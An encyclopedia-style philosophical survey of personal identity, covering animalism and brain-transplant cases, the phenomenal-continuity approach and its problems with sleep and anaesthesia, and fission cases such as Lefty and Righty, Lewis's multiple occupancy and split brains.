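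Paul Snowdon tried to weaken the verdict by telling the story from the other side, a tactic Bernard Williams had used in a 1970 case about torture. Suppose a brain tumour will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a donor's. You will lose your memories and plans and acquire the donor's. That would be a terrible side effect, but it isn't obvious that you couldn't survive the operation. Madden agrees that the story is somewhat persuasive, but thinks it becomes less so once we imagine the patient waking up. The patient protests that the name and family he is given aren't his, and attempts to "re-educate" him begin to look sinister.

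In 2007 Mark Johnston raised a problem about the middle of the operation. Before the cerebrum reaches its new head, machines might keep it alive and active in a vat. If it can still support thought and consciousness there, which is contentious, then there is a person in the vat, whom Johnston calls a remnant person. On the animalist's account this person isn't you, because you are lying on the table. The animalist then has to explain where the remnant person came from.

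If this person was already in your head before the operation, there were two people inside your skin, and animalists face the problem they raised for everyone else. If the person wasn't there before, the surgeons created a person just by cutting away the tissue around a cerebrum, and they will presumably destroy that person when they connect the cerebrum to a new body. Animalists then have to explain how a conscious being could begin or end this way. Unlike the original transplant case, this objection doesn't depend on intuitions about who wakes up.

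### Shrinking the animal

Francescotti (2021), in *Animalism with Psychology*, describes a conflict between three attractive beliefs: that we are animals, that we can persist without psychological continuity, and that we go with our cerebrum when it is transplanted with the right sort of psychological continuity. "New animalists" try to keep all three by denying the common assumption, shared by animalists and their opponents, that no animal would go with its cerebrum. They say that the surgeons cut an organism down to the size of a brain, move it and replace the parts it has lost. On this view, the remnant person that exists during the move is you, and is still an animal.

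Madden defends this view with biology. He thinks an organism persists through the mechanisms that maintain it, which vary between kinds of organism. Besides running its basic chemistry, an *E. coli* bacterium switches on the machinery for digesting lactose when glucose is scarce and lactose is plentiful. It also tends to keep swimming while conditions are improving and to tumble at random when they aren't. Animals with nervous systems also maintain themselves by perceiving, learning and acting. In an adult human, memory, language and planning contribute so much to this self-maintenance that, in Madden's view, most of the causal links between the animal's past and its future run through the cerebrum. He concludes that if surgeons separated the cerebrum from the rest of the body, the animal would go with the cerebrum. If an injury destroyed the cerebrum instead, the remaining links would be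 enough for the animal to survive in a vegetative state.

This has some odd consequences. After a transplant, the body breathing on the table is a new organism, but after an injury, a body exactly like it would be the old one. The animal that receives the cerebrum also seems to perish because surgeons gave it a healthy organ. Madden answers with examples from gardening. A cutting is a new plant that begins when someone detaches it, and a small plant grafted onto a larger one can lose its separate existence. In the transplant case, the body on the table is the cutting and the cerebrum is the parent plant.

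The examples show that organisms can begin by detachment, but the parent plant is a poor model for the cerebrum. The plant goes on feeding itself without help, while a cerebrum in a vat depends on machines for nearly everything that keeps it alive. Olson thinks that a detached cerebrum is no more an organism than a detached liver is. Madden can reply that thinking is part of how a human animal stays alive, but in the vat thinking no longer helps with that.

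### The thinking part

Another response to Johnston is that you are something in your head that was thinking all along. Parfit came to this view in 2012. He held that an animal thinks by having a part that thinks, much as it digests food by having a stomach that digests it. The thinking part is the person, and the animal thinks only in the sense that it has you as a part. Strictly speaking, there is then only one thinker, so you needn't wonder which one you are. On this view, you would go with your brain if it were transplanted, and the remnant person in the vat would also be you.

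Parfit thought many people already believe something like this. Nancy Cruzan, an American whose cerebrum had stopped working, lay in a vegetative state for seven years before she died. Her parents put two dates on her gravestone, one for when she "departed" and a later one for when she was at peace.

If Parfit is right, we may be only a few inches tall, and few of us have ever seen one another. Olson finds this acceptable because the view would solve so many problems. He is more worried about why the brain, rather than the head or the whole animal, should be what strictly thinks. Parfit seems to need the principle that a thinker contains only parts directly involved in its thinking, so that an animal can't strictly think because it has feet. By the same reasoning, an animal can't strictly walk because it has ears. Something smaller would do the walking, and it is hard to say whether it would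 include the swinging arms or the toenails. The principle might also imply that no single thing does all of a person's thinking. You use different neurons to imagine a friend's face and to recall her name, so one thing would imagine and another would remember, and neither would do enough to count as a person.

Brains also don't persist in the way Parfit wanted people to. Your brain existed before it could support any thought, and after your death it could spend years in a jar of formaldehyde. If you are your brain, you could be in that jar, with no psychological continuity. To avoid this, Parfit could say that you are a *functioning* brain, which shares its matter with the ordinary brain but ceases to exist when thought becomes impossible. Olson asks why we shouldn't then also believe in waking brains, which cease to exist when we fall asleep, or sober brains, which cease to exist when we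 get drunk. The ordinary brain would also still be there, with the same neurons and apparently the same thoughts, so the problem of two thinkers would arise again, this time between two brains.

Jeff McMahan, whose account Parfit built on, says that we are embodied minds. He holds that a person persists through the "physical and minimal functional continuity" of the parts of the brain in which consciousness occurs. You don't need to keep your memories or your character, as long as enough of this tissue survives and works well enough for you to be conscious. A woman with advanced dementia can therefore be the same person she always was. On this view, none of us was ever an early embryo, and a person who enters a permanent vegetative state ceases to exist. McMahan argues on this basis that it may be permissible to destroy embryos for research or to take organs from patients in that state. His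 account implies that a person doesn't survive as a dead brain preserved in formaldehyde, but it doesn't explain how a mind is related to the part of the brain that can be preserved.

McGee (2016), in *We Are Human Beings*, objects that McMahan's transplant story shows only how we might redefine "person" if such operations became routine. McGee argues that our present concept includes bodily identity, since we would identify a man with severe amnesia by his appearance, and the police would use his fingerprints. This support is weak because appearance and fingerprints are only evidence of who he is. McGee is more persuasive in warning that a slightly different operation, such as moving only half of the brain, can undermine a verdict that seemed clear.

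Unger holds that a person persists only if something physical continuously sustains their basic mental capacities, which makes his view more physical than most psychological ones. These capacities form a core psychology of a kind that nearly all of us have. It includes the capacities for experience, reasoning and intention, but not the memories and traits that distinguish one person from another. You could therefore survive total amnesia, and you would go with your transplanted brain. Unlike Parfit's Narrow criterion, Unger's condition doesn't strictly require the same brain. But it is a condition for our persistence, not an account of what we are, so the thinking-animal argument still applies to it. Every human organism began as an embryo with no core psychology, so on the usual view of organisms none meets his condition.

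### Living tissue and its owner

People who think that experience depends on living tissue have good reason to prefer these views to a purely psychological one. Identity theorists, for example, may doubt that an uploaded mind would feel anything. On biological theories, experience depends on living processes, perhaps including the ways an organism keeps itself alive. These theories fit easily with Madden's view that thinking is one of those ways.

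But we can know which process a pain is without knowing what has the pain. The process occurs in neurons that are part of a brain, which is itself part of an animal. Madden offers two comparisons. A car has a dent because a small part of its surface has one. But an animal doesn't walk by having a smaller part that walks, even though it could walk just as well with a finger missing.

If pain is a condition of a part, as a dent is, its subject is the smallest part of the animal whose condition is enough for the pain. That part might be smaller than the whole brain, and different experiences in one life could have different subjects, since hearing needn't involve the visual cortex. If pain is more like walking, an activity of a larger system, its subject is the system that takes in information through its senses and acts on it, most naturally the animal. A perfect brain scan would show which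 neurons were active, but not which of these views is correct.

Biological theories of consciousness could matter more to the problem of the remnant person. If living cerebral tissue is enough for experience, a cerebrum in a vat could be conscious, and animalists have to explain where its subject came from. If experience also requires a brain stem, a heartbeat and a body that regulates its own chemistry, the cerebrum may feel nothing, and then there is no remnant person to explain. That would answer Johnston's objection to animalism, but it wouldn't show that animalism is true, because the thinker might still be a part of the animal that needs the rest to think, as a stomach needs a heart to digest.

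## The stream of consciousness

In "The Self and the Future" (1970), Bernard Williams described what seems to be one procedure in two ways that lead readers to opposite conclusions about who ends up in which body.

In the first case, two people, A and B, enter a machine that exchanges their memories and characters, so that the person with B's body afterwards remembers A's life, and vice versa. Before the exchange, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other, and he asks A to choose, for purely selfish reasons, who gets the money. It seems sensible for A to choose the person with B's body, as if A were about to move into that body.

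In the second case, a man tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. You are frightened, and it is no comfort when he adds that he will wipe your memory first, because people with amnesia still feel pain. He will also change your character and give you false memories copied from the brain of another living person. Finally, he says that the other person will get your memories. He has now described what happened to A, but at no point in his story does it become obvious that someone else will feel the pain.

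Williams cautiously sided with the fear, which suggests that we go where our bodies go. Dainton and Bayne (2005), in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, think the puzzle goes away once we separate psychological continuity from phenomenal continuity, the link between experiences that flow into one another. Williams doesn't specify in either description where the experience goes. We easily imagine A's experience carrying on in B's body when we read about the exchange, but when we read the threat, we imagine a single stream of experience in which the memories fall away and the pain begins.

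To separate psychological continuity from continuity of experience, Dainton and Bayne add a "stream diverter" to Shoemaker's brain-state transfer device. It moves only the flow of experience from one brain to another. *Persistence Without Personhood* (Gottlieb, 2021) describes their two cases. In the first, both devices operate, so your psychology and your stream both move to Smith's brain. In the second, your psychology moves to Smith's brain but your stream stays in yours. Dainton and Bayne think you leave your body in the first case and stay in it in the second. They conclude that you go with the stream, since your psychology moves and your brain stays put in both cases. The argument assumes that a stream could pass from one brain to another, and if brains produce experience, it is far from clear what that would involve.

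### Experiences had together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* gives the example of Mary, who is driving with her fingers on a warm steering wheel while "Goodnight Irene" plays on the radio. She feels the warmth and hears the song, and there is also something it is like for her to have the two experiences together, but there is nothing it is like to have her experience of the song together with your experience of this page. In *Phenomenal Unity*, a chapter of *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton (2008) calls this relation between experiences co-consciousness. He takes it to be primitive, so he doesn't explain it by a shared inner space or a single act of awareness.

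The relation also holds across short stretches of time. Suppose someone plays the notes C, D and E slowly on a piano. You hear C giving way to D, and then D giving way to E. When E sounds, you no longer hear C, though you may remember it. Your experiences of C and E still belong to one stream because each overlaps with your experience of D. A stream of consciousness is a chain of such overlaps, and any two experiences in the chain are phenomenally continuous. The chain can last from morning until bedtime, even if you forget its earlier parts.

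Peter van Inwagen objects that we can't find out whether a consciousness has continued without first finding out whether a thinker has. This resembles Butler's complaint about memory and has a similar reply. If co-consciousness is a relation between experiences, we can say that two sounds are experienced together without saying who hears them. But treating the relation as primitive explains little to anyone who doesn't already feel they understand it. Bayne instead says that experiences are unified when they are parts of a larger experience. In a 2011 review of Bayne's *The Unity of Consciousness*, Shoemaker complains that this explains little without an account of what makes them parts of it.

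### Is the stream enough?

Labukt (2023), in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity*, gives a simple case for the approach before criticising it. While you close your eyes and enjoy the taste of a piece of chocolate for ten seconds, aliens might painlessly replace your memories or your body. If the enjoyment continues without interruption, it is hard to believe that you no longer exist at the end, or that you have no selfish reason to care whether the person tasting the chocolate then gets a second piece or hours of torture.

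Losing consciousness permanently looks like death. Dainton and Bayne ask how you would feel about becoming a zombie that behaved just as you do. Many people would think this ended their existence, even though some sort of functioning mind would continue. Like McMahan's view, this approach implies that a person can survive severe dementia, because the patient still has experiences. This fits our ordinary fear of the disease.

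These are still reactions to described cases, and Williams showed how much a description can affect them. Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to avoid relying on such reactions. When you think to yourself that 2 + 2 = 4, you can be certain that the thought exists and that you are thinking it. The thought takes at least a few milliseconds, so you can also be certain that you have lasted that long. The same holds for each further few milliseconds of unbroken experience. Since identity is transitive, you last as long as the stream does.

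If this is right, survival doesn't require anything that a stream of consciousness can continue without. A scientist could erase your memories while you were thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 without interrupting the stream, so memory isn't necessary. Aliens could destroy all of you except a working cerebrum during the same few milliseconds of thought, so being the same animal isn't necessary either, unless Madden is right that an animal can shrink to a cerebrum. Duncan admits that his argument doesn't apply to that kind of animalism.

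Duncan thinks that theories allowing several ways of surviving, of which a stream of consciousness might be one, tend to contradict themselves. Suppose a person could persist by keeping either the same brain or the same right arm. If surgeons attached Peter's right arm to Quinton, Peter would be Quinton, who has his arm, and also the one-armed man who still has his brain. Quinton and the one-armed man would then have to be the same person, even though they are two people.

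The first part of the argument is more doubtful than the second. Duncan relies on the widely accepted view that if you are aware of a thought in the ordinary way, you can't be wrong about whose it is. This view is most plausible for the part of the thought you are having now. By the time you reach "4", you may be aware of the first "2" only through very brief memory, and Jane's quasi-memory of Venice shows that an apparent memory can mislead us about whose experience it was. Duncan can answer that the whole thought is present in one experience, and he invites doubters to pick a shorter thought. The argument then depends on whether a single experience lasts through time and whether each experience overlaps with the next. People who believe in very brief selves deny at least one of these claims.

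### Getting through the night

Even if Duncan is right, he has shown only that you persist for as long as you stay awake or dreaming. The stream apparently stops in dreamless sleep and under general anaesthetic. If survival required an unbroken stream, even a successful operation under general anaesthetic would end the patient's existence. The bridge problem is how a person defined by experience can survive a period without any.

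Galen Strawson accepts that selves end at such gaps, while Berkeley denied that there are any gaps. In 2011 Gustafsson proposed that the stream can continue across them, because your last experience before dreamless sleep is co-conscious with your first on waking, as if nothing had come between them. Labukt thinks this is possible but objects that Gustafsson's evidence is a handful of introspective reports, and that people who have just woken up don't report their experiences reliably. The proposal also wouldn't make survival very secure, since you would be replaced by a new person if the two experiences failed to join one morning.

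Most defenders of the approach appeal to the *capacity* for experience instead. In *The Phenomenal Self*, Dainton identifies a subject with a system of such capacities. While you sleep, you have a capacity to hear an alarm and a capacity to smell smoke, though neither is active. They belong to one subject because, if both were active, you would hear the alarm and smell the smoke together. Your neighbour's capacity to smell smoke isn't part of the system, because nothing he smelled would be co-conscious with anything you heard. The same test applies over time. Your capacities at 3 a.m. and an instant later belong to one subject because, had they been active, they would have produced a continuous stretch of experience. A series of such links connects you when you fall asleep to you when you wake.

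Uzgalis (2008), reviewing Dainton's book, objects that many people have the same range of possible experiences, so we can't use the range to determine which of this morning's streams continues yours. An exact replica of you would have the same range too. Dainton can reply that his test is whether two sets of capacities would yield one stream, and yours and a replica's wouldn't. But something must make this true while nobody is experiencing anything.

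Duncan argues that whether a capacity for consciousness persists depends on the parts that produce the experience. You have this capacity if your parts are arranged so that you are conscious or would become so with suitable stimulation. An alarm clock or a splash of cold water counts as suitable, but rebuilding your frontal lobe doesn't if it is one of the parts that produce your consciousness. He suggests that capacities at neighbouring times are the same only if the parts they share would be enough for consciousness alone.

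For example, suppose your consciousness depends on 100 parts and could manage with any 60. If surgeons replace 10, the remaining 90 are enough, so your capacity for consciousness survives. They can do this ten times, until none of the original parts is left, and you will still exist. If they replace 50 parts at once, the remaining 50 are too few, and you cease to exist even though the patient wakes up feeling fine.

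So something other than experience keeps you in existence at night, and for a physicalist it is most likely part of your brain. This is close to McMahan's embodied mind view, except that the brain matters only because it can produce a stream of consciousness, so perhaps a different material would do as well. Dainton thinks you could survive even if your brain gradually turned to silicon, provided your capacities stayed the same. Duncan is agnostic about whether the parts belong to a brain or there is only one part, an indivisible soul. This lets nearly everyone accept the theory, but it also means nobody can yet say which operations you would survive.

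### Trouble under anaesthetic

Labukt argues that the intuitive appeal of the stream view doesn't carry over to views based on the capacity for consciousness. Suppose aliens anaesthetise you and Barack Obama, destroy all of your body except the tissue that produces your consciousness, and put that tissue in Obama's head in place of his own. Hours later, someone wakes up remembering winning re-election. On a capacity view, this person is you. Labukt suspects that fewer people would accept this than if you had stayed conscious throughout. But it would be very strange if an ordinary anaesthetic turned an operation you could survive into one you couldn't, so one of the two reactions must be mistaken. Unger thinks it is the reaction to the conscious case, because the continuing experience distracts us.

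The same thing happens with gradual replacement. Imagine that aliens replace the neurons that produce your consciousness with perfect copies, one at a time, over ten seconds. If you taste chocolate throughout, you seem to survive along with the taste. If you are unconscious, this looks little better than removing the whole mechanism and putting in a copy ten seconds later, which would kill you on both Dainton's view and Duncan's. Yet both say that you survive the quick gradual replacement in either case. McMahan says that you survive it in neither case, so he has to say that the person enjoying the chocolate ceases to exist halfway through.

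It is also doubtful that survival requires a continuous capacity for consciousness. In another of Labukt's cases, a surgeon taking out your tonsils accidentally gives you a drug that slightly alters your brain's structure, so that for a short time no stimulation could make you conscious. Your brain then reverses the change, and the patient wakes up on schedule. On Duncan's strict view, the surgeon has killed you and somebody new has woken up. Dainton and Bayne find that sort of result highly implausible, so they allow a person to survive through a second-order capacity, where the brain will regain its capacity for consciousness if left alone. But then you would die if the surgeon had to give you an antidote, even if it worked just as quickly and restored exactly the same structure.

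Dainton has also considered allowing a "defective" capacity, which needs only minor repairs. Labukt responds with cases of increasingly severe damage, ending with one in which the surgeon dissolves the mechanism in acid and a machine rebuilds it from the same particles. Labukt is inclined to think you would survive even this, though many readers won't be. As a theorist allows more damage, less remains in the sleeping brain that deserves to be treated like a stream of consciousness.

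If you survived the acid because the same matter produces your consciousness before and after, you couldn't survive ordinary life, since most of that matter will probably have left your brain within months. If we make an exception for slow replacement, someone could collect the old matter as it leaves and build a second brain mechanism from it, and both people would be you. An indivisible soul would avoid these problems because it has no parts to replace, but few defenders of the phenomenal approach want to appeal to one.

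Labukt doesn't conclude that the approach is false, because its rivals also give strange results when tested this way. Duncan is willing to accept what his strict view implies about a person who briefly loses the capacity for consciousness, and he suggests that others might avoid this result by allowing a person to return after a gap if enough of the same parts return. Still, the approach was attractive mainly because we seemed to need only to follow the experience. Under anaesthetic there is no experience to follow, so its defenders have to choose between rules about neurons, and they can't do this by considering an experience such as the taste of chocolate.

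### A self in the story

In *The Unity of Consciousness* (2010), Bayne rejects the view that a self is a stream of consciousness, because a stream can't continue across gaps in consciousness. He also rejects the view that a self is the machinery that produces the stream. That machinery still exists during dreamless sleep, but it could produce more than one stream at a time, and Bayne wants a self's experiences at any moment to be unified by definition.

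Bayne calls his view virtual phenomenalism. Mendelovici (2011), in a *Review of Tim Bayne's The Unity of Consciousness*, explains that on this view every experience represents a self as its subject, and experiences you have together represent the same self. This self does not exist apart from our representing it. Sekatskaya (2017), in *Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness in Synchronic and Diachronic Aspects*, describes how Bayne extends the idea over time. Hercule Poirot is the same detective from one novel to the next because Agatha Christie wrote him that way, and you are the same self through life because your brain represents you that way. On this view, you persist through a dreamless night just as Poirot persists through the gap between two novels.

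But Poirot doesn't exist. Bayne answers that we call Poirot fictional because there are real detectives to contrast him with, whereas there are no selves of a more real kind than ours. Shoemaker objects that we can still contrast such selves with real things of other kinds, such as tables and brains. Sekatskaya suggests that an argument like Williams's is also a problem for Bayne. Such an argument might have the torturer tell you that by tomorrow your brain will represent a self with a different past. You will probably be as frightened as before, so changing the self your brain represents doesn't seem to be enough to make the pain somebody else's.

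### Surviving, but not as a person

Gottlieb assumes for the sake of argument that we are subjects of experience who persist by phenomenal continuity. He denies that such continuity is enough for us to survive as persons in Locke's forensic sense, as beings who can be responsible for their actions and have reason to care about their own futures.

Gottlieb imagines that John dies and wakes up in an afterlife. John's stream of consciousness continues, but he has no beliefs, desires or memories and can't form any. He goes on a luxury cruise and eats lobster, but he can't tell anyone what he is tasting or want more of it. Gottlieb compares this to Ned Block's example in which you are deep in conversation and suddenly notice a pneumatic drill that has been running outside for fifteen minutes. You presumably heard it all along but did nothing with the experience, and all of John's experiences are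 like that. Gottlieb concludes that John, while alive, has no selfish reason to care what happens on the cruise.

The obvious objection is that John might be in agony. Gottlieb answers that on some theories a pain hurts only if the person having it wants it to stop, and John can't want anything. If those theories are wrong and pain hurts by its own nature, John has much to fear, just as Williams's victim did.

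Gottlieb's other case is about blame. John murders Bill, and a machine then gives John a new psychology without interrupting his stream of consciousness. The resulting man is gentle, remembers nothing and can't imagine wanting to kill anyone. Gottlieb thinks he is the same subject as the murderer but not even a candidate for blame, and that this would be so even if John had arranged the procedure himself. Locke might well have agreed, though many people would feel that John had got away with it.

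Gottlieb also discusses a 23-year-old woman in a vegetative state whose brain Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned in 2006. When they asked her to imagine certain tasks, her brain responded much as healthy volunteers' brains did. Gottlieb says that unless the woman can access her conscious states, she has lost what matters in survival. But she is a poor match for John, because a patient who understands a request and imagines what she is asked to seems to be using her mental states, which John never does.

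### Who can accept it

The phenomenal approach requires experience to be real and to come in unified streams, but is compatible with different accounts of what experience is. Identity theorists and property dualists can both say that the capacity for experience belongs to the brain, while substance dualists can say that it belongs to a soul. A panpsychist might ground this capacity in physical parts that have simple experiences, but would then have to explain how those experiences combine into one stream, and why a person's stream stops in dreamless sleep if the experiences of the parts continue.

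Functionalists have more difficulty separating the stream of consciousness from psychology. If an experience is a state with a certain causal role, it is hard to see how a machine could move all of your psychology to Smith's brain and leave your stream behind. According to Uzgalis, Dainton himself admits that psychology and the stream may be inseparable. Shoemaker thinks phenomenal continuity is a form of psychological continuity, since experience is plainly psychological. A functionalist can therefore accept that streams matter, but has less reason to think they could override memory and character in Williams's puzzle.

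Illusionists have the least reason to accept the approach. Frankish thinks the private qualities that seem to fill the stream are an illusion. If he is right, whether your stream has continued is only a question about brain processes, and it isn't obvious why these should matter more to your survival than the processes behind your memories and plans. Kammerer (2024) argues in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* that phenomenal states probably have no special role in grounding value compared with their closest non-phenomenal counterparts. Someone who agreed with him could think they would lose little by becoming a zombie.

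## When one person divides into two

Surgeons sometimes remove a whole cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, even the left one, which normally controls speech. Nobody doubts that the patient who wakes up is the same person who went to sleep. Psychological and phenomenal views imply that a person would also go with her brain if it were transplanted. If that is right, she should survive if surgeons destroyed one hemisphere and transplanted the other. In 1967 David Wiggins asked what would happen if surgeons transplanted both hemispheres, each into a different body.

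### One thing cannot be two

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the two recipients Lefty and Righty. Suppose that any later being who is psychologically continuous with you is you. Then we can reason as follows:

1. Lefty is psychologically continuous with you, so you are Lefty.
2. Righty is psychologically continuous with you, so you are Righty.
3. If you are Lefty and you are Righty, then Lefty is Righty.
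4. But Lefty and Righty are two people.

This is a contradiction, so psychological continuity can't be enough for identity.

The proof assumes that either hemisphere could support your memories and character. Parfit thinks this may be true of some people, and that if it isn't, we can imagine a technology that would make it true.

You might, without contradiction, be only one of the two. But you have the same relation to both, so nothing seems to make you Lefty rather than Righty. A soul could make you one of them by going with that half, and some dualists use fission to argue for souls.

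Or perhaps Lefty and Righty are one person with two bodies and a divided mind. In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, Parfit takes this possibility seriously and imagines being able to disconnect his hemispheres at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last problem, so he divides his mind, works on one calculation with each hand, and reunites his mind to write up the better result. It seems natural to say that one person did both calculations. But Lefty and Righty never reunite, and they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met. We could instead call them two people who together make up a third, but if they fought a duel, we would have to decide how many people were fighting.

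Appealing to the stream of consciousness doesn't avoid the problem. In Parfit's exam, each stream seems to continue directly from the single stream before it. Each loses only half the visual field and the feeling and control in half the body. On Dainton's account, the last experience before the division could overlap with the first in each branch. Both branches would then be phenomenally continuous with the earlier stream, and the same four steps lead to the same contradiction.

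Division also causes trouble for Duncan's argument that you last as long as your stream of consciousness does. Suppose you divide while you are thinking that 2 + 2 = 4. Lefty and Righty both finish the thought, and each seems entitled to be certain of having begun it, but they can't both be right if only one person began it.

Physical views can face the problem too. Sider points out in *All the World's a Stage* that it arises for any relation that can branch, including bodily continuity. Most animalists can say that you are neither Lefty nor Righty, because your organism is still on the operating table without its brain. But organisms can also divide, as amoebas do.

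### A rule against branching

The most common repair is to add that a later being is you only if nobody else at that time is continuous with you. Under this rule, neither Lefty nor Righty is you. You cease to exist when the surgeons divide your cerebrum, and two new people begin to exist. The rule isn't circular, because we can count the people who exist at one time without knowing which earlier people they were.

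Suppose one hemisphere is already safe in its new body. On this view, you live if the surgeon drops the other one, but die if she transplants it successfully. A patient who wanted above all to go on existing would have a reason to want her to drop it. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" If you survive because your brain keeps working, it is strange that keeping more of it working should kill you.

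A defender can point out that other facts about people depend on what happens elsewhere. A woman can stop being her father's only heir because he has another child. But she loses only a legal position, and we don't usually think a person's existence could depend on others in this way.

### Two people all along

David Lewis proposed the multiple-occupancy view, on which nobody dies in fission because Lefty and Righty both existed before it. They shared a body and a mind until the operation separated them.

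It usually relies on a theory of temporal parts, on which people are made up of parts that exist at different times, just as a football match is made up of a first half and a second half. Your childhood is one part of you, and a much shorter part exists only now. Lewis calls the short parts person-stages. In his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), a stage is a physical object that walks, talks and thinks like a person but doesn't last long.

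For Lewis, a person is a maximal collection of stages that are all R-related to one another, where relation R is mental continuity and connectedness. "Maximal" means that no other stage could be added without breaking this condition. A stage S from before the operation is R-related to both S1, one of Lefty's later stages, and S2, one of Righty's. But S1 and S2 aren't R-related to each other, because relation R has to run in one direction through time. So no person contains all three stages. One person contains S and S1, another contains S and S2, and the two share their stages from before the operation. In *Homunculi are people too!*, Gilmore counts it in Lewis's favour that this result follows from the definition of a person and not from a special rule for fission.

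Lewis also argues that person-stages exist. One could appear out of thin air and vanish, and another just like it could immediately appear in the same place. There could therefore be a world of such stages with the same qualities in the same places as ours, and the same causal relations. Lewis thinks nothing more could distinguish our world from that one, so ours is a world of stages too. Someone who believes that people are wholly present at each moment is likely to object here, because the two worlds could differ if a person's lasting existence is something over and above those qualities and causes.

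Lewis's view also has the strange result that two people exist before the operation because of what will happen later, even though you are then just like any other single person. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945.

Lewis hoped to show that relation R and identity could both be what matters in survival. Parfit objects that this fails if Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for many years. Before the operation, Lefty's present stage is R-related to stages far in the future, so Lefty has what matters, even though those stages belong to Righty, a different person.

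Lewis replies that before the operation the two share every thought, so neither can have a desire to survive that is only about himself. The most they can want is "let us survive", which could mean that at least one of them survives or that both do. Lewis thinks the first, weaker desire is the important one. Righty's long life satisfies it for both of them, so Lewis has to say that Lefty got what he wanted, even though Lefty died within days of the operation. Lewis adds that we must all have this weaker desire, even if we don't expect to divide. His reply makes the view consistent, but it concedes much of what Parfit wanted.

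### Whether identity is what matters

In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit compares two operations. In the Single Case, surgeons transplant half of your brain after the other half has been destroyed, and you survive. In the Double Case, they transplant both halves, and the two resulting people are called Lefty and Righty. Lefty has the same half of your brain and the same memories in both cases, so your relation to him is the same. The only difference is that Righty also exists in the Double Case. Parfit argues that if your relation to Lefty contains everything that matters in the Single Case, it must also do so in the Double Case, where Lefty isn't you. He concludes that identity isn't what matters.

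He compares this to a community in which every child has a twin, and children who lose their twin suffer psychological damage. Parents there think it matters greatly that each child has a twin. Then some children are born as triplets. They have no twin only because each has two siblings. None of them suffers, which shows that having at least one sibling was what mattered.

The argument doesn't depend on a psychological view. As Parfit (1993) notes, someone who cared only about keeping enough of the brain to support minimal mental functioning could also accept the argument, since each recipient has that much of the brain.

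Another of Parfit's arguments doesn't involve division. Suppose surgeons can cure a fatal defect in your brain cells by replacing them all with healthy replicas. They could replace a hundredth of the cells at a time, or remove all the old cells before inserting the new ones. If survival requires the same brain, you survive the first procedure but not the second. Parfit thinks the order of removing and inserting can't matter in itself. If your ceasing to exist consists in nothing more than this difference in order, then ceasing to exist can't matter either.

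Mark Johnston objected that this reasoning would show that nothing matters. If physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles, which don't matter in themselves. Parfit answered that by "consists in" he means a closer, partly conceptual relation. On his view, once we know all the facts about someone's brain and psychology, the only remaining question is whether to call the later person "you". Knowing how the particles move wouldn't tell us everything about a person in that way. His answer works only if there is no further fact about who is who, so a believer in souls has no reason to accept it.

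If relation R is what matters, this has consequences for ordinary lives too. Identity is all-or-nothing, but you are less strongly connected to yourself in old age than to yourself next year. Parfit concludes that caring less about your distant future for this reason need not be irrational.

Some philosophers agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters but deny that fission preserves what does matter. Savage (2018), in *What Matters in Survival*, calls them Parfitian singularists and collects reasons for their position. Raymond Martin finds it nearly impossible to project oneself into two futures at once. Christine Korsgaard's work suggests that making plans presupposes one future self to carry them out. Susan Wolf asks how we would divide a person's property and obligations between her successors. Savage adds that most of us would be horrified to enter a machine that gave us pleasant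 illusions forever, even though our psychology would remain continuous. She thinks what matters includes a life's course through the real world, which only one successor could continue.

Parfit distinguishes what gives you a reason for special concern about a future person from what makes that future good. Wolf's question is mainly about the second. Sharing your house and marriage with Righty could make life after fission much worse, but this doesn't make Lefty's pain any less your concern. Martin's difficulty is more serious because it is about the special concern itself. But if someone told you before the operation that Lefty would be tortured afterwards, you would probably be afraid, and hearing that Righty would be tortured too would hardly reassure you. This suggests that we can fear two futures separately even if we can't imagine having both together.

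### Living with half a brain

Real cases partly support the assumption that one hemisphere can be enough. Parfit mentions people who lost the use of half their brain through a stroke or injury with little psychological change, and hemispherectomy is a more drastic example. But surgeons usually perform it on children, whose brains adapt more easily, and the hemisphere they remove is usually already badly damaged. A child who learns to speak with the right hemisphere doesn't show that each half of a healthy adult's brain contains her memories and character. The operation also leaves only one person who could be the patient, so we can't use it to decide what happens when there are two.

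One might argue from these cases that a normal head already contains several minds. If the remaining hemisphere supports a mind after the operation, and nothing inside it has changed, perhaps it supported one before. The same could be said of the other hemisphere, so counting the mind of the whole brain, there would be three. Madden resists this reasoning with the example of a car. All of the car except its passenger door has an engine and wheels, and would be a car if someone took the door off. But while the door is attached, that part isn't a second car, because the engine and wheels function to move the whole vehicle. In Madden's view, the brain likewise functions to coordinate the whole animal, so the animal is the only thinker.

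### Split brains

In split-brain surgery, surgeons cut the main connections between the brain's two hemispheres to stop seizures from spreading. Patients behave normally most of the time. Experimenters test them using the fact that each hemisphere receives information from the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand.

If an experimenter flashes the word "hat" on the left, the patient says he saw nothing, because the left hemisphere, which controls speech, didn't receive the word. Yet his left hand can pick out a hat from a group of hidden objects. If the experimenter flashes "pencil" on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, and asks the patient to use both hands to find what he saw, the hands search independently, and each discards the other's target.

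Roger Sperry, who studied split-brain patients, concluded that the surgery created "two separate spheres of consciousness". Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, concluded instead that there is no whole number of minds that these patients have. Parfit came to a similar view. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, explains why this threatens psychological theories of identity. If we explain what a person is in terms of a mind, and we can't always count minds, then the concept of a person is in doubt too.

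Patients don't report a second personality taking control. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, even those with a hand that moves against their will experience it as an annoying limb, not as somebody else. This is weak evidence for a single mind, because a second mind in the right hemisphere would usually be unable to speak.

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the standard account. They tested two patients and confirmed that neither could compare objects shown on opposite sides of the visual field. But the patients could report, aloud or with either hand, whether and where something had appeared anywhere in the field. Pinto's team concluded that the surgery had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

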